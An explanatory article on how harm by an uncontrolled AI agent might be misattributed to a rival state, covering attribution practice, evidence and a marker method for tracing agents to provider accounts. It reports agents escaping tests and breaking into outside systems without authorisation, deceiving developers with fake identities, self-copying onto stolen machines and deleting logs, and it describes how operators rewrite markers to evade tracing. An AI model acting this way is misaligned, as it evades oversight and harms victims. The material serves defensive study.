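# Misattribution of rogue AI activity to rival states during geopolitical tension

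## The scenario and the terms it uses

Misattribution of rogue AI activity means blaming a government, or some other party, for harm that an AI system did on its own. The subject belongs partly to cybersecurity, where identifying who is behind an intrusion is an old problem and often slow to solve, and partly to the study of international crises, where governments have more than once acted on a wrong reading of an event. Investigators could once assume that a person was behind every intrusion, but in 2026 several AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside systems during tests without being told to.

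Suppose two nuclear powers are in a standoff over a blockaded island. An AI agent that escaped a company's test environment three weeks ago has been breaking into machines to run copies of itself, and neither government knows it exists. One night the break-ins have two side effects: the scheduling system of a large port goes down in one country, and an electricity operator in the other loses its control screens. Each government has long assumed that the other's hackers are inside its infrastructure, so each concludes that the other has begun an attack.

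### Five links

For that story to end badly, five things have to happen in turn, and any of them may fail to.

1. An uncontrolled agent does harm that somebody notices. An escape may well end sooner, because the operator sees odd traffic and shuts the system down, or because the agent does nothing that a victim would feel.
2. The victim cannot tell at first what did it. This link fails if the operator comes forward quickly, or if the logs leave little doubt that software was working unsupervised.
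3. The victim blames a rival state. It might instead suspect a criminal gang, or decline to name anyone.
4. Investigators recognise the true cause late, after the accusation has begun to have effects.
5. The response goes against the rival. Here too there is slack: a government may confine itself to a protest, and some of the work is the same whoever did it. A hospital that patches its servers shuts out a spy and a stray agent alike.

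A chain of events like this is less likely than it seems when told as a story. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. The 50% is only an illustration, since nobody has numbers for the real steps. The steps also affect one another. A standoff makes the rival a likelier suspect, and a government that has publicly accused someone has less reason to keep investigating, so the same tension that leads to the accusation also delays its correction. Even if a later step fails, the earlier ones can still do harm, because a government that withdraws its accusation after a week has spent that week looking for the wrong intruder.

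### The vocabulary of blame

*Attribution* is the process of working out which machine, person, organisation or state is behind an incident. Investigators often identify one of these without the next. For example, they may know which rented server the traffic came from but not who rented it. Governments mostly want to identify the *sponsor*, the person, organisation or state on whose behalf somebody ran the operation. Investigators can look for the sponsor by comparing *tradecraft*, an attacker's characteristic tools, techniques and habits, across incidents. An AI agent without a sponsor still has tradecraft, presumably learned largely from human writing about human attacks, so the comparison could point to a sponsor when there is none.

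*Public attribution* is a government's or company's open statement of who was responsible for an incident. It is a political act as well as a finding, because a government may know who was responsible and keep quiet, or name someone before it is sure. *Misattribution* is assigning an incident to the wrong party, whether by honest error or because someone planted evidence. A *false flag* is an operation designed to look like someone else's work.

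A *prior* is the probability an analyst gives an explanation before weighing the evidence of the particular case. An analyst who starts out thinking a state 99 times likelier than an escaped AI, and then finds evidence that is ten times likelier if an escaped AI did it, should still think the state about ten times likelier. Some official bodies hold similar priors. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarises the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably from Russia, China or other hostile states. *Mirror imaging* is assuming that another actor reasons and chooses as the analyst would. For example, an official who would switch off a port only as a prelude to war assumes that whoever switched off this one was preparing for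 war. The error can be greater with an AI agent, which may have had no intentions about the port at all.

*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, for example from intrusion to armed force. A *catalytic conflict* is one that a third party's actions set off between two others. The third party in this scenario is software, and starting the conflict need not have been its goal.

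### Tools, threat actors and lost control

An *uncontrolled AI agent*, or *rogue AI*, is an AI system that takes actions in the world which no person or organisation directed or authorised, whatever the cause. The definition does not depend on motive, so it covers an agent that acts this way because of a badly configured test as well as one that works to evade its makers. Some writers use "rogue" more narrowly. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Can AI actually go rogue* argues that the word does not fit the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It says the agents were working out how to break the system in front of them. The difference hardly matters for assigning blame, since the victim sees the same intrusion either way.

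*Loss of control* is the condition in which an AI system's operators cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it. An agent can also act without authority while its operators are still able to stop it, and the best-documented cases seem to be of this kind. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

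Whether that hour counts as loss of control depends on the definition. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reserves the term for a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The paper also discusses a US Senate bill of September 2025, whose broader definition includes a system that operates beyond its intended scope. On a plain reading, AISI's agents would meet the bill's definition but not the stricter one. The stricter definition is more useful here because it separates an agent that misbehaves briefly from one that its makers cannot bring back under control.

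Policy research on autonomous cyber agents treats them either as tools, which run campaigns for someone, or as threat actors, which have escaped their operators' control and work for no one. The question of who sent the agent has an answer only in the first case. A tool can become a threat actor when it pursues aims its operators did not intend, when many agents interact in ways nobody planned, or when an adversary tampers with its instructions. Blame is especially hard to assign when a hostile state did the tampering, because that state contributed to the incident but neither built the agent nor chose every target.

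Official language mostly takes the tool view. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors' work without much changing their goals. That is probably right about most of what the agency sees, but it also leads analysts to look for a hostile actor behind the activity. Csernatoni and Pawlak, in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, describe the boundary between AI-assisted operations and autonomous cyber capability as blurring, which would make the tool view harder for outside observers to apply even where it is true.

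### Where the error comes from

The traces may fit several culprits. An agent that logs in with stolen passwords, works through rented servers and uses public attack tools looks like many other intruders. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven warning signs of lost control. One is the unauthorised acquisition of resources, which a victim may find hard to tell from a gang stealing computing power. In such cases the evidence is too thin to identify the culprit, so people decide on some other basis, usually what they already believed, without anyone having lied.

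Deliberate framing is a different problem. Agents already mislead people about who is acting. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulations in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra used fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such activity, and no real developer was involved. Convincingly imitating a foreign intelligence service would also be much harder than inventing a developer. A false flag may be more likely to come from an agent that a military service trained for covert work, which could go on disguising itself as somebody else after its operators had lost control of it.

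Analysts can also misread clear traces. The logs might record an intruder working at an even pace for nine days without a break, on forty networks at once. Analysts who have seen that volume of activity only from large state teams may conclude that one is responsible.

I would not expect one remedy to serve for all of this.

Better logging helps when evidence is thin, but it does little against planted evidence, which may look more convincing than real evidence. Neither better logging nor checking for planted evidence helps when an analyst has an accurate record but explains it out of habit.

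A state's attack could also be wrongly blamed on a rogue AI. A state whose hackers are caught in a rival's network could claim that an AI, its own or someone else's, had escaped control. This excuse is easy to make and hard to refute, because investigators would have to show that a person gave an order. People would also be ready to believe it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* suggests that readers might wonder whether AI attacks, "or even rogue AI", connect the recent run of hacks and outages. A government that wrongly accepted the excuse would let the real attacker go unpunished and encourage other attackers to use it.

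The remaining error is to mistake an accident for an attack. In April 2010 a faulty McAfee antivirus update made Windows computers restart endlessly, and during a standoff the same fault might be mistaken for sabotage. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, described a harder case in Axios' *The Big One* (2026), in which a state that has already broken into the systems behind food and water supplies loses control of an AI agent there, and the agent accidentally causes an outage. A victim that blames that state would be right about who broke in but wrong about what it intended, and in a crisis intent matters most.

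### The scenario in print, and what agents can do now

Several writers have described parts of this scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which players advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to ask whether China, terrorists or an AI was behind it. The Al Habtoor Research Centre describes a state that mistakes simultaneous automated intrusions in several sectors for preparation for a major crisis, and responds forcefully before it has full information. The tools in that account still belong to someone, so it covers misread intrusions but not intrusions without a human sponsor.

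In a fictional scenario from policy research, an AI prototype built for American espionage escapes its test environment in 2029. Months later, Western researchers attribute a series of intrusions at cloud providers to the Chinese army, until Chinese researchers report the same intruder in their own companies' networks. American intelligence analysts recognise the tactics but cannot tell the public what they know. The scenario illustrates how the true cause can stay hidden because the people who know it have reasons to keep it secret.

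The same research treats sustained loss of control as speculative, with good reason. To stay out of control for months, an agent would have to buy or steal computing power, keep to its aims despite drift, and survive developers who know its weaknesses and may have built in a way to switch it off. Early escapees might fail before they did much damage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues object to calling the risk speculative at all, since complex systems in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have repeatedly gone beyond their operators' ability to intervene. These precedents support the idea that operators can lose control for a time, but they are little evidence of persistence, because an aircraft beyond its pilots' control does not acquire the resources to keep itself running. Misattribution requires much less persistence, since an agent that is out of control for a few days during a tense period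 could be enough to start an accusation. A long-lived agent matters mainly because of what happens while the response is aimed elsewhere.

AI agents can already break into computer networks, at least when no one is actively defending them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*; an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, a configuration error let them start further inside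 the network than intended, and no security team was responding. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

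## How investigators work out who is behind an intrusion

Identifying who is behind an intrusion takes several steps, which different people usually carry out. Investigators collect the traces the intruder left and group the incident with others that look like the same intruder's work. They then link these incidents to an organisation, and the organisation to a state. Finally, officials decide whether to name the state publicly.

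Herbert Lin argues in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that the purpose of attribution determines how far it needs to go. A network administrator who wants to block the traffic needs to identify only the machine. A prosecutor needs to identify the person operating it, and a government considering retaliation needs to identify the party ultimately responsible. When an AI agent acts without direction, no person is operating the machine, but an investigator who has found it may still look for a responsible party and settle on a government.

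### From traces to a named government

Security staff call the traces of an intrusion indicators of compromise. Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe three types in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*. Some are single items, such as an internet address. Others are calculated, such as a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. The rest are patterns of behaviour, such as phishing emails in a certain style to junior staff, followed by remote logins. How hard anyone looks depends largely on the damage, and a company that sees no obvious harm may improve its defences without trying to find out who broke in. A rogue AI agent that only steals computing power might therefore go uninvestigated many times, and investigators would have no record of it when it later broke something important.

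Investigators next group related events. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its procedure for this in 2025. It normally requires at least two related events before it opens an "activity cluster". For example, it can open one if two banks report the same malicious file and a blog post links that file to a phishing campaign, even if nobody knows who is responsible. Analysts promote a cluster to a "temporary threat group" when they are confident that a single actor is behind it, usually after at least six months of observation. A permanent name requires strong evidence from several reliable sources about the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims. The team can move faster when a major incident produces a lot of data. Even so, activity by a rogue AI agent that operated for only a week would probably never advance beyond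 an activity cluster, and a government in a crisis would want an answer well before six months had passed.

The labels analysts use for attackers don't easily fit an AI agent without a sponsor. Unit 42 tags each cluster as state, criminal, mixed or unknown, and it must determine the motive before giving a group a permanent name. The sample categories in Google's naming scheme are China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and cybercriminals. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, uses a common list of attackers: states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders. An analyst who suspected an uncontrolled AI could tag the activity as "unknown", but someone would have to resist pressure to choose a more informative tag.

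Tying a cluster of intrusions to an organisation is a separate problem, as Mueller stresses, because analysts can be right that one intruder carried out a dozen break-ins but wrong about who it was. They often make the link by identifying an individual. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, investigated the online name "cpyy", which an intruder had used in several breaches. Registration data connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder labelled "office", with pictures of military hats and a building, which Hartley matched to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several kinds of source agree. An AI agent has no personal life to trace in this way, so investigators can use this method only if the agent has left traces of the people who built or started it.

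Forensic evidence seldom settles whether a state was behind the organisation that carried out an intrusion. A government can hand the work to a criminal group or a contractor, which *Honing Cyber Attribution* treats as a serious obstacle to holding states to account. International law has its own tests for when a state is responsible for what such a group does. Intelligence agencies have an advantage over companies in linking an intrusion to a state. In 1998 American officials discovered Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions at the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Investigators added intercepted communications and human sources to the forensic evidence, and checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Those sources, rather than the traces in the networks, let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable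 certainty.

A state's options for responding to an intrusion depend mainly on whether it knows who was responsible, according to Rupp and Paulus (2023) in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*. But publishing evidence may expose how the accuser got it, so governments vary a lot in how much they show. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a destructive attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later. He didn't state a link, but the press took it as an accusation. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers by name and listed six victims, though it published little of the forensic evidence. The United States blamed Russia for election-related hacking in October 2016, and a later government report still offered little forensic evidence, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions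 After Tallinn 2.0*.

Rid and Buchanan argue for publishing more, partly because outside experts can then test the conclusion and add to it. The argument seems stronger when the intruder is an uncontrolled AI agent, because its developer might recognise it from the published addresses and commands.

Intruders usually react when a report exposes them, and analysts also study that reaction. The operators of a Spanish-language espionage campaign called Careto dismantled it within an hour of a public report, and one Chinese group stopped for 41 days after its exposure. An unsupervised AI agent might carry on as before, which analysts could mistake for brazenness, since some state groups do keep going after exposure.

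### Three layers, and how sure anyone is

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into layers. At the technical layer, investigators try to work out how the intruder got in and what it did. At the operational layer, they combine forensic findings with other intelligence and the political background to judge what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. At the strategic layer, they consider who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical layer to the strategic one, because a log can show how someone entered but rarely why.

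Investigators may also use a political suspicion to decide where to look for technical evidence, which can save weeks or send everybody in the wrong direction. The quality of the result depends on the investigators' skills, how careful the intruder was, and how much time is available. Rid and Buchanan warn that in a serious case, political events may move faster than the investigation.

Analysts are seldom certain who is behind an intrusion, so they state how confident they are in their answer. The security company Sophos uses "high confidence" when several sources provide consistent, good-quality reporting, there are few gaps and assumptions, the potential for deception is low, and analysts have given some consideration to alternatives. Even high confidence does not mean certainty. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks enough corroboration.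 Unit 42 also grades each source from A (reliable) to F (reliability unknown) and each piece of information from 1 (confirmed) to 6. It initially gives its own monitoring data an A, then lowers the grade if the intruder may have interfered with the logs. Grading reduces the risk of relying on bad records, but analysts can still misinterpret accurate ones.

Firms and agencies use different scales to express their confidence, and one word may cover several judgements. Suppose analysts are 95% sure that the same actor was behind a set of break-ins, 90% sure which organisation that was, and 90% sure that the organisation was working for a state. Their confidence in blaming the state should be about 77%, lower than for any single step. If they report only an overall level, readers can't tell which step is weak.

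Rob Joyce, then cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, said that a White House statement naming a culprit reflects "100 percent" confidence, according to SC Media's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*. His examples were the attack on Sony Pictures and the NotPetya malware. That confidence may have been justified in those cases, because the agencies could check the evidence against their own intelligence on the suspects, but people ran both operations, not a rogue AI. The security company TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* includes a scoring system for evidence and a test of competing hypotheses. That test can help identify a rogue AI only if investigators include one among the hypotheses.

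### What each kind of evidence is worth

| Evidence | What it can show about a human attacker | How it misleads | What is left when no human is at the keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network infrastructure | Links between break-ins; rental and registration records | Attackers hijack, rent and share servers | Rental records, perhaps in a stolen name; sometimes the developer's own cloud address |
| Code | A common author, if few people have the code | Public tools are everywhere, and code leaks | Perhaps which model wrote it, but not who was using the model |
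| Tradecraft | A match with a known group's habits | Anyone can copy published habits | Habits learned from human writing, which may match a known group by chance |
| Language and working hours | A likely country or time zone | Both are easy to fake | Very little, except perhaps the hours when staff started the agent |
| Choice of target | Who stood to gain | Several parties may want the same thing | A clue to the agent's task, or only to which machines were open |
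| Motive | A shorter list of suspects | Analysts have to infer it, and accidents can look deliberate | Possibly a goal that has nothing to do with the victim |
| Intercepted communications | Orders, reports and complaints | Fragments lack context, and outsiders cannot check them | No order to intercept; possibly a developer's staff discussing a missing agent |
| Human sources | Who gave the order, and why | Sources may lie or know only a part | Nobody abroad who knows about it; possibly an employee of the developer |

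Network infrastructure probably loses the least value as evidence when the intruder is an AI agent, because the agent still has to run somewhere and send its traffic through something. But it can produce a false match if an agent looking for weakly protected machines takes over one that a state's hackers already control. The agent's traffic would then come from an address on some agency's list of that state's servers.

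Code is strong evidence when it is rare. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the espionage program Duqu, because both contained modules not in general circulation. Language models weaken that inference, since one model can write similar code for thousands of unconnected users. They also make it harder to identify attackers by the ability an attack required. Building Stuxnet took detailed knowledge of the Iranian plant and probably a set of the same centrifuges for testing, which ruled out nearly everyone but a few governments. That reasoning still holds for attacks that need rare hardware, but not for skilled work inside an ordinary company network, which GPT-6.2 Astra did cheaply in the British tests.

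A rogue AI agent could also show several habits that analysts associate with states. Rid and Buchanan suggest that an intruder who keeps attacking a target it has already breached may belong to a large organisation with a confused chain of command. Many copies of an agent that do not share information would leave the same pattern. Analysts also take heavy effort against a minor target as a sign that the attacker valued it, but an agent can make that effort even when the target matters little to it. Restraint can also suggest a state. The former US official Richard Clarke thought that Stuxnet felt as if Washington lawyers had governed it, because it checked its target before doing damage. A model trained to avoid needless harm might be just as careful.

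Working hours and language lose most of their value as clues when the intruder is an AI agent. The Chinese officers charged in 2014 had set their servers to go quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, which matched office hours in Shanghai. In the Careto case, analysts at the security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in file names and an encryption key. An intruder can forge either kind of clue. An AI agent can work at any hour, but its break-ins might still follow its developer's office hours if engineers start test runs when they arrive at work. An analyst could then mistake these for the hours of a foreign unit in the same time zone.

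An intruder's target and motive are hard to judge even when the intruder is human. One espionage program searched infected machines for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", from which investigators could infer a good deal about its owner's interests. A small power cut is much harder to interpret. According to Rid and Buchanan, it could be a warning, a failed attempt at something larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. If an AI agent caused it, the power cut could also be a side effect of a task unrelated to electricity, and studying the rival state's interests would not reveal that task.

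Intercepted communications and human sources provide the best evidence that a state ordered an intrusion. Finding no sign of an order is evidence against it, and that evidence is stronger if the agency usually detects the rival's operations this way. The analyst in the earlier illustration starts out thinking a state is 99 times more likely than an escaped AI to be responsible. If the agency would catch some sign of an order in 30% of the rival's real operations, finding none should lower the odds only to about 69 to 1. If it would catch a sign in 90% of them, the odds should fall to about 10 to 1. An agency with poor sources therefore learns little from finding nothing, and it may assume the rival was disciplined enough to hide the order. A recording of the rival's officials asking one another what had happened would be much stronger evidence that they hadn't ordered the intrusion.

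### Recognising an agent and finding its owner

Speed combined with adaptation indicates an AI agent more strongly than speed alone, because ordinary attack scripts have been fast for decades. An agent can read an error message, change its approach within a second or two, and do the same on many machines at once. Some mistakes may also suggest a language model, such as trying a made-up password, repeating a step that has already worked, or leaving polite comments that explain its code. None of this is proof, and newer models probably make fewer such errors.

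Evidence that an AI carried out an intrusion does not establish whether anyone directed it. In the 2025 campaign GTG-1002, a suspected Chinese state group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and the victims' logs would have shown machine-like behaviour even though people were directing the AI. To tell whether an AI was someone's tool or acted alone, investigators need the instructions it received, which are usually in the records of the company that runs the model. Most capable agents send each request to a model on a provider's servers, so the provider can log the request, the response, the time and the account used. The account records may include a name, a payment record and the operator's original instructions.

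An AI agent is hard to trace because the victim does not know which provider to ask, and the provider does not know which of its many sessions caused the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link the agent to an account. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a marker in something the agent is about to read. This might be a file name containing a random code. The investigator notes when the agent reads it and sends the marker, with a narrow time window, to each provider. Each provider searches its requests from that window for the marker, and a match identifies the account. The providers run the searches themselves, so the investigator does not see other customers' sessions.

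Searching for an exact code works when nobody is trying to hide. In the paper's tests, the search recovered every reference code placed in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a server's reply. Getting the code to the model was harder, because software that summarises a web page may drop it. Codes in visible text and file names survived best.

A malicious operator could put a filter in front of the model to remove or reword such codes. To get around this, Chocron and colleagues use markers in the meaning or style of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Each marker is too common to identify anyone on its own, so the investigator secretly draws several from a long list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain enough of them. The table gives results with five markers per session, of which the provider required four for web pages and hacking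 sessions and three for conversations.

| Setting | Marked sessions found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible markers, but not which five are in use, and rewrites any it finds. The list for conversations had 30 entries. To be certain of escaping a three-out-of-five test, the operator would have to suppress 28 of them, while suppressing 15 would work half the time if the provider's detector were perfect. In the tests, targeted rewriting made marked conversations much harder to find, but with nine markers per conversation the provider still found 84.7% of marked sessions. The rewriting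 also more than doubled the length of messages and removed 28% of the names in them. An operator could instead discard every session that looked marked, but at one strict setting this would also discard 84% of the unmarked conversations.

False matches matter most here because they can lead investigators to blame the wrong party. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the search window, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 innocent matches beside the guilty one. A stricter setting in the paper cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent matches, but found only 79% of marked conversations. The paper therefore treats the output as a ranked list for people to review. Such a list may be enough for a provider deciding which accounts to examine, but it would be a poor basis for a public accusation without further checks.

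The hacking results are the closest to the scenario but have the least evidence behind them. They come from one small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, attempting fifteen practice challenges, and the estimate of false matches is based on 150 sessions. In both the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the extra text may explain part of the detector's success.

An uncontrolled agent may be easier to trace this way than one run by a criminal, because nobody is deliberately filtering what it reads. If it reads the marker through a provider's model, the provider logs the marker before the agent can react to it. Investigators may not need to plant a marker, since any unique and long enough text can serve as one under the paper's method. A victim could supply a passage from a file that the agent opened, if the provider had kept its logs.

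Planting a marker in advance is harder, because the investigator has to predict where the agent will go next.

### Records that the victim does not have

The method depends on an honest provider, and Chocron and colleagues do not analyse cases where the provider is compromised or colluding. That assumption seems reasonable when the agent belongs to a customer. But if the agent escaped from the provider's own tests, the company that holds the logs also caused the damage. It may not connect its odd readings with a break-in elsewhere, or its lawyers may advise it to wait. If it is in the rival country, its government may not let it answer investigators.

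The paper uses the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 to show how evidence can be split between a victim and the company running the agents. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began reconstructing the intruder's actions, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation it was running. No one knew whose agents were responsible until the two investigations came together, and nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to step in. A victim can therefore do good forensic work, and even stop the intrusion, without learning where it came from. The same problem arises with human intruders, but the missing evidence is then often in a hostile state's offices, where spies know to look. When the intruder is an AI agent, the evidence may be in a company's evaluation logs, which an intelligence service watching foreign armies has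 little reason to check.

An agent that had copied its model onto stolen computers would be even harder to trace. It would make no requests to a provider, so investigators would have no account to trace and no provider logs to search using the marker method. The owners of the stolen machines might notice unusual electricity use or network traffic, but those records would only identify another victim. The agent might also be able to delete the logs on those machines. Investigators would then need the original developer to have noticed and recorded the copying, and to be willing to show that record to a government that was already blaming someone else.

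## AI-assisted attacks traced to human sponsors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed the best-known AI-assisted attack so far on its own service in mid-September 2025. Over ten days, it examined its records of the model's use, worked out the extent of the operation, and banned accounts as it found them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company's public report, blames a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

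The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Its operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told the model that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value, mostly using publicly available tools.

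The operators made the main decisions. They approved the move from mapping a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take. In one sequence in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of its requests. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. This division of labour doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility, because people chose the targets.

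The model was also less reliable than the percentages might suggest. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The summary's description of the peak speed was corrected a day after publication, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

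The full report explains how the attack worked but gives no reason for naming China and includes no indicators of compromise. The public summary says Anthropic has "high confidence" in the attribution but doesn't explain why either.

Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave reasons for attributing the campaign to China in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared inactive during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

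The overlap in infrastructure could be the strongest of these reasons, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing which servers overlapped and who else had used them. The working hours are weaker evidence, because a private contractor or a criminal gang in China might keep the same hours and take the same holiday. They are slightly better evidence when they come from the provider's records than from a victim's logs, because the provider can see when people gave the model instructions, while a victim mostly sees when the model acted.

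Many security researchers objected to how little Anthropic had published. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise and described techniques that existing tools already detect. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who found no "attribution hint" in the report either. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish such evidence so that others can search for the same attack.

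Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it had information-sharing agreements. This answers part of the objection, since those organisations could protect themselves and perhaps test the attribution. The public still had to rely on the company's account. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer.

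Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers a separate dispute about how much of the work the AI had done. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders could not tell which tasks the AI had sped up or how often people had stepped in. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

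An AI company may well have a commercial reason to make its model look powerful, so the 80 to 90% figure deserves some suspicion. But a lower figure would mean that people did more of the work, which would strengthen the case for a human sponsor. Klein didn't call the attack fully automatic. He told CyberScoop that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and guessed that the same operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

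Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a doubt more relevant to who was responsible. She found it odd that a Chinese state group with access to private models would use a major American one, whose provider was likely to notice. She inferred that the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. That is possible, but her inference relies on what she would have done in their place, which can lead to mirror imaging. The group may have thought Claude was the best tool available and expected its cover story to hold.

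The evidence that people directed the attack is much stronger than the evidence about whom they worked for. Anthropic could see operators choosing targets and approving steps. Its claim that they worked for the Chinese state may well be right, but it depends largely on material that only the company and its partners have seen.

### Google's Russian-speaking hackers

By September 2026, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, Google reported one that found and exploited weaknesses without a person involved.

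The evidence came from a staging server that the attackers had carelessly left exposed to the internet, where they kept tools and stolen data. It held a system called exploit_agent, which several AI models ran together. When the maker of a popular web application released a security update, the system compared the old and new code, worked out what the update fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. Data on the server suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

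Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking but didn't name a group or a state. The description rests on Russian-language comments in the code, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that one comment, in a configuration file, labelled the system's keys for accessing AI models as for automatic exploitation.

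Realitatea's *Google* (2026), a Romanian news report, points out that the comments don't prove that the Russian state coordinated the attack or that the attackers live in Russia. Many people outside Russia speak Russian. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from the previous eight months, includes a criminal group that speaks both Russian and Ukrainian.

Some of the press changed Google's wording. *Google*, a Bulgarian report from 24 Chasa, says in its headline that Russian hackers created the AI and calls them a Russian group in its first sentence. It mentions only later that the clue was the language. The change is small and probably careless, but during a confrontation with Russia many readers would take "Russian hackers" to mean the Russian government.

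Even if the comments are genuine, they only help to identify who set the system up, not who was directing it on a particular day. If the owners had lost control of exploit_agent, or forgotten to switch it off, its files would have contained the same Russian comments while it went on attacking websites. Nothing in the reports suggests this happened. The system was doing what its operators had apparently built it to do, and they were storing the proceeds.

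Otto describes an attack with no human at any stage of the intrusion, whereas Google said that the attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to appear only in the next three to six months. So exploit_agent was probably a simpler operation, and people had certainly bought or stolen the access it needed and put the parts together.

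### A Russian spy and two Chinese students

The same September 2026 Anthropic report describes two espionage operations with more specific published evidence about the people behind them. One, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and focused especially on military drones. The attackers' AI agents checked whether security products detected their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions.

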